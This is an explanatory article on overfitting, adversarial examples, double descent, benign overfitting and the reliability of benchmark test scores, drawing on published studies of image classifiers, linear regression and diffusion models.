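# What adversarial vulnerability and overfitting imply for the limits of deep learning systems

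## What are overfitting and adversarial examples, and what is inferred from them?

Overfitting and adversarial vulnerability are two weaknesses of machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model overfits when it fits accidental features of its training examples, which makes its predictions on new data worse. It is adversarially vulnerable when someone can make it fail by deliberately changing an input slightly. Statisticians knew about overfitting long before deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Adversarial vulnerability drew wide attention only in 2013 and 2014, when researchers found that networks that recognised objects in photographs with high accuracy would mislabel the same photographs after changes too small to see. Both weaknesses are now premises in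 arguments about what deep learning cannot do, and some writers go on to draw conclusions about how AI will affect society.

### Learning from examples

The basic setting is supervised learning, in which each example consists of an input x (say, the pixel values of a photograph) and a label y (the name of the object in it). A model is a function f that maps an input to a predicted label. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a neural network may have millions of them or far more. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is; the simplest is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Training searches for parameter values that make the average loss over the examples small.

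Low loss on the training examples is not worth much for its own sake, since somebody already knows their labels. The aim is low average loss on whatever else the same source might produce. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, write R[f] for the expected loss on a fresh example and R_S[f] for the average loss on the training sample S. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

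gap = R[f] − R_S[f], and therefore R[f] = R_S[f] + gap.

The identity is a tautology, as they admit, but it is useful because once training has made R_S[f] small, the gap is the only remaining concern.

Nobody can compute R[f] exactly, because that would require all the data the source might produce. Researchers usually estimate it by testing the model on examples held back from training. The training error is the fraction of training examples the model gets wrong, and the test error is the fraction of held-back examples it gets wrong. The measured generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

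Hardt and Recht derive a simple bound for a function chosen without seeing the n test examples: with probability 1 − δ, its true error exceeds its measured error by no more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.2 percentage points. The derivation does not work for the training error, because training fits the function to the examples used to measure that error. For the same reason, a test set becomes less reliable if researchers repeatedly use it to choose between models.

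### Ten points and a polynomial

Bishop (2006), in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, drew ten points from one period of a sine curve, added a little random noise to each, and fitted polynomials of different degrees to them. A straight line, which has two coefficients, cannot rise, fall and rise again as the sine curve does, so it fits both the ten points and new ones badly, which is underfitting. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, one for each point, and passes through every point exactly, so its training error is zero. But it swings wildly between the points, and its error on 100 new points from the same source is very large. A third-degree polynomial does not fit the training points exactly, but it predicts the new ones far better.

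The straight line's coefficients are about 0.8 and −1.3. The ninth-degree polynomial's coefficients mostly alternate in sign, and the largest is about a million in size. Its huge terms cancel almost perfectly at the ten points, only to reproduce the noise there, and they cancel much less well between the points.

Overfitting depends not only on the model's flexibility but also on the amount of data, the noise in it and the fitting method. Given 100 training points instead of ten, the same ninth-degree polynomial follows the sine curve closely. It also does well with the original ten if the fitting procedure adds a small penalty for large coefficients, a technique called regularisation. At one penalty strength, no coefficient exceeds 100. Too strong a penalty makes the fit poor again.

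Zero training error is an unreliable sign of overfitting in neural networks, despite what the example suggests. Hardt and Recht report on a network with about 1.6 million parameters trained on only 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network labelled every training image correctly, and it still labelled between 86% and 89% of the test images correctly, depending on the regularisation, where guessing would get 10%. The generalisation gap of about 11 to 14 percentage points is large, but it does not by itself establish overfitting, because it only compares one model's results on two sets of data. Establishing overfitting requires comparing the model's predictions with those it would have made had it not fitted the accidents of the training data. In some families of models, the test error even falls again as the model grows past the size at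 which it can just fit the training data, a pattern known as double descent.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Research on deliberate attacks against learned classifiers began before such attacks became well known. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces it back to 2004 and to spam filters. These linear filters added up a weight for each word in an email and compared the total with a threshold. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past such a filter while keeping the message readable. Spammers used the same approach, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate email.

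In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that accurate deep networks also fail in this way, and on changes that people can hardly perceive. They took an image x and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a particular wrong label, while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This procedure adjusts the image while keeping the network's parameters fixed, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images. They reported success on every sample, for all the networks they studied. In one example, the network labelled a set of randomly chosen photographs of different things "ostrich" after they were altered.

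The changes that make an adversarial example are small, but it matters more that they are chosen to cause errors. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, the classifier still got about half the images right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable. Changes of about 0.06 that were chosen to cause errors brought its accuracy down to zero.

Images altered to cause errors in one network often caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They then altered test digits to make the first network misclassify them. The second network got 5.9% of these altered digits wrong, and 43% when the alterations were strengthened to an average size of 0.1. Random noise of that size produced 2.7% errors. The two networks had no training examples in common, so accidents of a particular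 training set are unlikely to fully explain the errors, as the paper concluded.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much cheaper method. The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

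altered image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

This method takes one step instead of a long search. The picture used to demonstrate it became the best known in the field. A network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of size ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture with these figures.

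A single example like the panda doesn't show how often such errors occur, but the same paper also reports error rates for handwritten digits. One type of network, which had a test error of 0.94% on unaltered digits, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that a test allows. It is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and may change. In the panda experiment, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters. The definition of an adversarial example has hardly changed since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes one as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a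 real input, intended to produce a wrong output.

### Average case and worst case

Overfitting concerns average-case reliability, which is how often a system is right on typical inputs. Researchers detect it by drawing new inputs from the same source as the training data and counting mistakes. To test for adversarial vulnerability, they take one input and search for any change within a small allowed range that causes a mistake. One such change is enough, because this tests worst-case reliability, which depends on whether any allowed input makes the system fail.

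The two can differ because failures can be extremely rare and still lie close to most inputs. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs have such a low probability that they almost never appear in a test set, although there is one near virtually every test case. Goodfellow and colleagues disputed part of this, finding that such inputs fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets. Adversarial inputs are still improbable on this view, because an adversarial change is aimed in one direction among thousands, and random sampling is very unlikely to find it.

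A model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without overfitting. Szegedy and colleagues tested a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on its weights. It did slightly better on new handwritten digits (20% error) than on the ones it was trained on (21.2%). They could still alter the training digits so that it got every one wrong, although this took about twice as much change as it took to fool the more accurate networks.

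A model can also overfit without being vulnerable to adversarial examples, so neither weakness implies the other. An artificial example is enough to show this. Suppose that all inputs fall into ten tight clusters, far apart from each other, with one training example in each, and that an annotator mislabeled two of the ten. A model that gives every input the label of the nearest training example has zero training error, but it repeats the annotator's errors on every new input from those two clusters. No small change can move an input from one cluster to another, so an attacker limited to small changes cannot alter the model's output.

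The choice between models can depend on which kind of reliability matters. Biggio and Roli draw curves for two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate on unaltered inputs but loses accuracy faster as an attack gets stronger. A buyer would choose that one if they expected no attacks, but might prefer the other if they did.

Distribution shift, a separate problem from overfitting and adversarial examples, is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it is later used on. A model might be trained on scans from one hospital, pass its test on further scans from that hospital, and then be used at another with different machines and different patients. Nobody has tampered with the images, and the model need not have overfitted its training data, but its average error at the first hospital no longer describes its performance at the second. *Dive into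 Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, states that all its rules about generalisation assume that training and test data are drawn independently from one distribution, and that if the distribution may shift, nothing follows about generalisation without a further assumption.

### Three kinds of claim

Researchers began drawing broader conclusions almost immediately. Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but fails elsewhere. They wrote that correct answers on test data do not imply that a model understands its task, and that one might even conclude that the model families in use are "intrinsically flawed". Yet they also thought the criticism of deep networks was somewhat misguided, because a deep network can at least represent a function that resists such attacks, while a shallow linear model cannot.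 OpenAI's account of the research moves from the panda to practical dangers. It describes pictures printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, one of which led a classifier to label a washer as a safe, and then discusses possible attacks on autonomous vehicles.

These conclusions need different kinds of support. A claim about how one model performed on particular data under stated conditions needs only a sound experiment. An example is the finding that a model's error on a set of digits rose from 0.94% to 89.4% when each pixel could change by 0.25. Concluding that a whole family of models is flawed requires the further premise that the cause is something all its members share and that no change in training would remove.

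A claim about reliability in use is a claim about how often, or under what circumstances, a system will fail where people run it. To infer this from test error, one must assume that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test data. An inference from an adversarial experiment assumes that someone has a reason to attack, knows or can find out enough about the model, and can change its input, and that the change will survive being printed, photographed or compressed. Both inferences also assume that the model's mistake will make the whole system fail, but a car with a second sensor, for example, may brake despite the mistake.

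Experiments on a classifier cannot by themselves establish how its failures affect people. Those effects also depend on who acts on the output, whether anyone notices the mistake in time, what harm it causes and to whom, and what would have happened without the system, since the people or older software it replaced made mistakes too.

An argument from a measured weakness to real harm can have strong premises at one step and weak ones at another. A spammer has a motive, writes the whole input and can easily try again, so spam filtering is among the cases where a measured weakness most readily leads to failure in use. The recipient may lose a few seconds, or a lot of money if the message is a fraud. The misclassification of a panda as a gibbon is a striking measurement, but nobody obviously gains from it. With autonomous vehicles, the possible harm is clear, but it is uncertain whether anyone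 could and would mount the attack on a real road. Claims by social critics about AI's effect on work or the distribution of power need further premises, about institutions as well as models.

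## Why can a network that fits its training data exactly still predict well?

Many neural networks fit their training data exactly and still predict well on new data. Arguments that overfitting limits deep learning often rely on a rule of thumb that a model with an exact fit has learned the noise in its training data and will predict badly. How much anyone can infer from a training error of zero depends on why these networks are exceptions to that rule.

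### The classical expectation

Statisticians split a model's expected squared error on new data into unpredictable noise, bias and variance. If we drew many training sets from the same source and fitted the same kind of model to each, bias would be the error in the average of the fitted models, and variance would be how much they differ from each other. In Bishop's sine-curve example, the straight line has high bias and the ninth-degree polynomial has high variance. More flexibility normally lowers bias and raises variance, so test error should follow a U shape as models grow, with its lowest point before models fit the training data exactly.

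Learning theorists reached a similar expectation by bounding the generalisation gap. Their bounds depend on the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly how freely its members can fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way with two labels. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central theorem that, with enough data, training error is a reliable guide to true error for every model in the class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the capacity is finite. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower.

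Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx), for example, have a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension. In neural networks, however, capacity grows with the number of weights, and many networks have far more weights than training examples.

### Training on random labels

A network might have a large capacity even though its training only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the functions it could represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the CIFAR-10 network that Hardt and Recht describe, replaced the labels of its training images with random ones and trained it from scratch with the same settings. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The random labels were unrelated to the images, so nothing learned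 from them could help classify new images. The table gives their results without added regularisation.

| Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. They could also fit images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing. The networks therefore learned the remaining signal while also memorising the wrong labels.

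This makes any bound that depends only on capacity useless for these networks. Such a bound is calculated from the network and the number of examples, which were the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, so it must give the same figure for both. The gap on random labels was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large even for the run on true labels, where the gap was about 14 points.

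Rademacher complexity, another measure of capacity, leads to the same result. To compute it, one labels each training input +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds the function in the class that best matches those labels, and averages the agreement over many rounds. A class that can match any labels gets the maximum value, 1, which makes the resulting bound trivial. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in their network.

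Explicit regularisation improves prediction, but it does not reconcile these results with the classical account. On ImageNet with true labels, test accuracy was 77.84% with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Without them it was 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout on, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

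Noisy data cause a further problem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. Suppose 10% of labels are unpredictably wrong, in both the training data and new data. No model can then have a true error below 10%. A model that fits its training data exactly has a training error of zero, so its generalisation gap is at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it has seen. A bound on the gap that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate cannot hold for such a model.

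All of this is consistent with the classical theorems, which give the conditions for a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. A model without that guarantee may still predict well on a particular source.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors combined the classical U and the second fall in test error into one curve, which they named double descent. The peak between the two descents lies at the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit the training data. They found the curve in neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees), and linear models with randomly generated inputs. Physicists had described the curve as early as 1989.

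*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact error of linear regression, which shows where the peak comes from. In the example used here, there are n = 100 training examples, each with p independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance 1. The signal strength, S, is the sum of the squared true weights. The example also assumes that the model always includes every input that matters, so any inputs added later have a true weight of zero.

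Least squares has one solution when p is below n. When p is above n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the formula assumes the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. The expected squared error on a new example, beyond the unavoidable noise, is then:

- for p ≤ 98: p / (n − p − 1)
- for p ≥ 102: n / (p − n − 1) + (1 − n/p) · S

For p from 99 to 101 the expected error is infinite. The fractions with n − p − 1 and p − n − 1 below the line are the variance, which comes from fitting noise. The term with S is the bias. With S = 10, the values are:

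| Inputs p | Variance term | Bias term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.91 | 12.02 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 9.00 | 9.11 |

Near p = 100 there is little choice of solution, and passing through every noisy point can require enormous weights, as it did for the ninth-degree polynomial. With 1,000 inputs there are many exact solutions, and the smallest one fits the noise with tiny weights on each input, so the variance term drops to 0.11.

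A second descent in error need not be benign. Here the bias term does not drop, because a hundred examples cover only 100 of the 1,000 directions in which the weights can vary. The smallest solution therefore misses, on average, nine-tenths of the squared signal. Always predicting zero would give an error of 10 on this scale, and the model with 1,000 inputs is only slightly better at 9.11. The lowest error beyond the peak is about 5.4, near p = 148, which is still five times the error with 50 inputs.

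In other settings the larger model does predict better. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider 40 examples and 100 weakly informative inputs, added in random order, with a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. Ignoring all the inputs gives a total error of 1.04, and no model with up to 40 inputs does better. Their formula gives an error of about 0.67 for the model with all 100, which is lower than for any smaller model but far above the 0.04 possible with perfect knowledge of the weights. When they added inputs in order of importance, the best model had fewer inputs than examples.

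The same formula implies that more data can make predictions worse. If p stays at 110 and n increases from 50 to 100, the variance term rises from 0.85 to 11.11, because the extra examples bring the model close to its threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this effect, which Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues had also found in deep networks.

In those experiments on deep networks, Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent across many tasks and designs, both as networks grew and as training went on. More label noise made it stronger. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) followed three networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels changed. In the first 100 passes through the data, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose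 until about pass 7,000, then fell again. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels just as well, but their test loss showed no second descent, so exact fitting was not enough to produce the recovery. Kubo and colleagues call the largest network's final state benign overfitting, although a falling test loss does not establish that its predictions came close to the best possible.

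Engineers may seldom see the peak in practice. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) found double descent in linear regression without a penalty on the weights, but the optimal penalty removed it. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because of regularising practices such as early stopping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the curve as proof that larger models always generalise better. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no complete theory of when the curve appears in deep networks.

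### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Benign overfitting is a stronger property than double descent, which only compares models with each other. A model overfits benignly if it fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts nearly as well as any model could. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, showed that whether the smallest-norm solution has this property depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Photographs, for example, vary a lot in overall brightness and very little in most other directions.

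Bartlett and colleagues use two versions of effective rank, a count of directions that gives less weight to those with lower variance. One version divides the sum of the variances by the largest variance. Ten directions of equal variance have an effective rank of 10, but one direction with variance 1 and nine with variance 0.01 have an effective rank of 1.09. The other version divides the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares, and gives about 1.19 for the second example.

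Overfitting is benign if three conditions hold as the training set grows. The effective rank of all the directions together and the number of strong directions must both be small compared with the number of examples, n. The remaining weak directions must have an effective rank much larger than n.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, and the inputs have variance 1 in five directions and variance 0.001 in 10,000 others. The overall effective rank is 15, and that of the weak directions is 10,000. The theorem limits the error caused by noise to 0.06 (5/100 + 100/10,000) times the noise variance, up to a constant factor. A hundred examples are enough to estimate the five important weights. The solution fits the noise by putting tiny weights on thousands of weak directions. A new input has unrelated values in those directions, so their contributions to the prediction mostly cancel.

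The earlier regression with 1,000 equally strong inputs meets only part of this requirement. It has many more directions than examples, so noise adds little error. But its overall effective rank is 1,000, ten times the number of examples, so the solution loses most of the signal.

The conditions are demanding and apply to a particular kind of model. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for some other ways of choosing among exact solutions, results can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data. Results from Gaussian examples may therefore not carry over to photographs or text.

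Neil Mallinar and colleagues argued in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) that many methods, including deep networks used in practice, overfit in a "tempered" way, between benign and catastrophic. When overfitting is benign, the extra error from fitting the training data exactly disappears as the amount of data grows. When it is tempered, that error levels off above zero, and when it is catastrophic, the predictions become useless, as they do at the peak of double descent.

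The standard example of tempered overfitting is the rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of labels are wrong in both the training and test data. With plenty of data, the copied label differs from the test label whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. The best possible rule would disagree with the test label 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that test error rose steadily as they randomised more labels, which also looks more like tempered than benign overfitting.

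### Implicit regularisation and early stopping

When many solutions fit the training data exactly, the training procedure or the design of the model can favour some over others without an explicit penalty. This preference is called implicit regularisation.

The mechanism is known exactly for linear models. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training inputs, because each step adds multiples of those inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it has the smallest norm of any weights that do. Zhang and colleagues used a method based on similarities between images to compute such a solution for a standard set of handwritten digits. Without regularisation, its test error was 1.2%.

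A small norm still doesn't explain good prediction in general, because what counts as small depends on how one represents the inputs. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the digits with a filter that picks out local patterns, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell to 0.6%.

In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) use this dependence when fitting polynomials. They scale the terms so that a high-degree term needs a larger coefficient than a low-degree term to have the same effect. The smallest-norm solution then uses low-degree terms for the general shape and high-degree terms mainly for what is left over, including the noise. They had to choose the degree carefully below the interpolation threshold, but almost any degree worked well far above it. Bishop's ninth-degree fit left no choice of solution, because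 exactly one polynomial of that degree passes through his ten points.

The source of the preference is less certain in deep networks. Many researchers credit stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, doubts that its randomness is essential. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on the whole training set did nearly as well. In others, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low loss, and these networks also gave competitive results. He argues that settings of the weights that fit the data and predict well take up far more of the space than those that fit the data but predict poorly. He grants that researchers still don't know why larger networks favour simple solutions.

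Early stopping means ending training before the model has fitted all it can, usually when its error on held-back data stops improving. It works when a network learns general patterns before it memorises errors in the training data, as the largest network of Kubo and colleagues did. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without regularisation, test accuracy reached 63.16% during training but ended at 59.80%. They chose the best stopping point using the test set itself, so the 3.4-point difference may slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit. The harm from further fitting therefore varied between data sets, and it can be considerable in adversarial training.

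### The dispute over learning theory

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these enormous networks are simple. They held to this in an updated version of the paper in 2021. Wilson replies that such measures have existed for decades. He starts from a bound that gives every possible model h a prior weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data, with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ:

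true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is the previous section's bound for held-back test data with one new term, ln(1/P(h)), which accounts for choosing the model after seeing the data. If a computer can store a model in b bits, we can give that model a weight P(h) of about 2^(−b), which makes the new term about b · ln 2. The size of the class of models does not matter, so a very flexible class is acceptable as long as training finds a model that compresses well.

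With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound for a network that compresses to 1,400 bits is about 10 percentage points above its training error. Without compression, the weights of Zhang's CIFAR-10 network take up about 53 million bits at 32 bits each, which makes the bound meaningless. Wilson cites Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used a refined bound of this type to show that a network with millions of parameters had a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

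Unlike capacity, this approach can distinguish true labels from random ones. Random labels can't be compressed, so describing a model that reproduces 50,000 of them from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. The added term then exceeds 100 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

Wilson also reproduces these effects without neural networks. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. This polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from similarities between examples, fitted CIFAR-10 with some labels altered and still made reasonable predictions. Exact fitting, even if it is a defect, is therefore not unique to deep learning.

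Part of the disagreement comes from terminology. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" to mean that a model can fit pure noise but predicts well when the data have structure. Bartlett and colleagues use it to mean near-optimal prediction after an exact fit to noisy labels, and the compression bound is weak in that case. If a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed at random, a model that reproduced every label would need at least 39,000 bits for the changed labels alone, which would add about 52 percentage points to the bound. More data would not help, because the number of changed labels would grow in proportion. For linear regression, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives conditions for benign overfitting in this second sense, using a modified classical argument that considers only small-norm models that fit the data exactly.

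Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more philosophical objection. The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models with a small generalisation gap, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model, such as its small norm or short description. This simplicity depends on the chosen language or encoding, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no similarly general theorem that connects it with good prediction. They argue that invoking "Occam's razor" here makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

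Sterkenburg and colleagues apply this to compression bounds too. The bounds are valid for any prior, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the data. They consider several explanations for this compressibility but endorse none. The world may be simple, the way people collect and label data may create simple patterns, or particular kinds of data, such as photographs, may have regularities that suit these networks. They also cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias toward simplicity in common networks suits image classification but not tabular data.

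The two positions disagree less than they appear to. Wilson is right that a valid bound can distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has only memorised, and that it was too strong to claim no such measure exists. But the bound does not explain why real data allow such compact models, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. No theorem about learning alone could explain this, since random labels do not allow such models. Measuring how well a network predicts does not require settling the question, because a test on held-back examples measures that directly.

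### Diffusion models

Most of this work concerns models that predict a label or a number. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, behave differently. To train one, engineers add varying amounts of noise to the training images, and the network learns to estimate the score. The score is the direction in which a small change would make a noisy image more probable. To generate a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and follows these estimates step by step.

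Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that a diffusion model cannot have a very small error on both its training data and new data unless the training set is enormous. The proof applies to any network design. When there is little noise, a model that fits its training data exactly points each noisy image back towards the training images it could have come from. That would be correct for new images only if the training images densely covered the space of possible images.

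For one standard way of weighting the noise levels, the required number of examples is at least (8σ√d)^(−d′/2), where σ is the lowest noise level, d is the number of values in an image, and d′ is the number of dimensions in which the images actually vary. If 8σ√d is 0.1 and d′ is 20, the minimum is ten billion images, and each increase of two in d′ multiplies it by ten.

Linear regression with fewer examples than dimensions has infinitely many exact solutions, and a preference for small norms can lead to one that predicts well. A linear diffusion model has only one best fit, so there are no equally good fits to choose between.

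Farghly and colleagues also trained image generators of increasing size on part of CIFAR-10 until they converged. The smallest produced poor images, the middle ones produced good new images, and the largest reproduced training images, which can expose personal data. As size increased, test error followed the classical U, falling and then rising, without the second fall known as double descent. Double descent may still occur in other settings, judging by the title of a September 2026 paper, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*.

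Farghly and colleagues identify two reasons diffusion models nevertheless work well in practice. The first is early stopping, which kept the test error from growing with the size of the network. The second is that engineers usually train a single network for all noise levels, which prevents it from fitting any one level exactly. In the researchers' experiments, training over a wider range of noise levels raised the training error and at first lowered the test error, but too wide a range raised the test error again.

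### What a training error of zero can show

Zhang's network reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 with both true and random labels, but its test error was 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. A network that fits its training data exactly can therefore predict well or do no better than guessing.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) uses a linear model to show that a model can also predict well while fitting its training data poorly. Each input combines one strong, informative direction with many weak, irrelevant ones. In the simplest case, the model learns from a single example. If the strong direction has a variance of 100 and there are 1,000 weak directions with a variance of 1 each, fitting that example exactly gives a test error of 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Scaling up those weights by the best factor reduces the test error to 0.09, but the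 model then overshoots the training label so far that the training error is 81. The setting is artificial, but it has no label noise, so memorised errors can't explain why the exact fit does badly.

Showing that an exact fit has harmed a network's predictions therefore requires a comparison on held-back data, for instance with the same network stopped earlier in training. The ImageNet run without regularisation provides such evidence, but the CIFAR-10 run does not. Claiming that overfitting no longer matters also requires evidence. The theorems on benign overfitting cover only particular models and data, many practical networks appear to show tempered rather than benign overfitting, and an average test error can hide what a network has memorised about rare cases or individual people.

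## Do good test scores show that a model will work on new data?

A good score on held-back examples is evidence that a model will do well on new data from the same source, as long as those examples have not influenced the model. They influence it if researchers keep adjusting their models to raise the score on one test set, or if the test questions appear in the training data. Even a valid score is evidence only about data from the same source as the test, and a model can score well by relying on cues that fail elsewhere. The measured harm from reusing test sets has been small so far, although this is the problem textbooks mainly warn about.

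### Using one test set many times

The earlier bound on how far a model's true error can exceed its measured error grows only slowly with the number of models tested, if researchers fix all the models in advance. For t models, √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) becomes √(ln(t/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the bound grows from 1.2 percentage points for one model to 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million.

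However, *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that researchers see the scores of earlier models before designing the next one. Hardt and Recht explain that the later models then depend on the test data, so the guarantee for models fixed in advance no longer holds. As an artificial example, suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. They reverse every set that scores below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote among the sets. The vote scores about 60% on this test, because the sets now get slightly more than half the answers right on average, but it scores 50% on new questions.

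Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether anything like this had happened to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same sources (for ImageNet, Flickr uploads from a similar period) and followed the original labelling instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new tests. The table gives some of their results.

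| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

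Every model did worse on the new images. The drops ranged from about 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where they cancelled roughly five years of progress. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. If e is a measured error and E the true error on the same source, then

e_new − e_old = (E_old − e_old) + (E_new − E_old) + (e_new − E_new).

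The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test, the second is the difference between the two sources, and the last is chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about 1 percentage point. We cannot separate tuning from a difference in sources using a single model's results, but results from many models can help. Each point gained on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the rankings hardly changed. If tuning had inflated the old scores, progress on the new tests should have slowed, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore doubt that reusing the old tests caused the drops in accuracy, and they think the new images were slightly harder.

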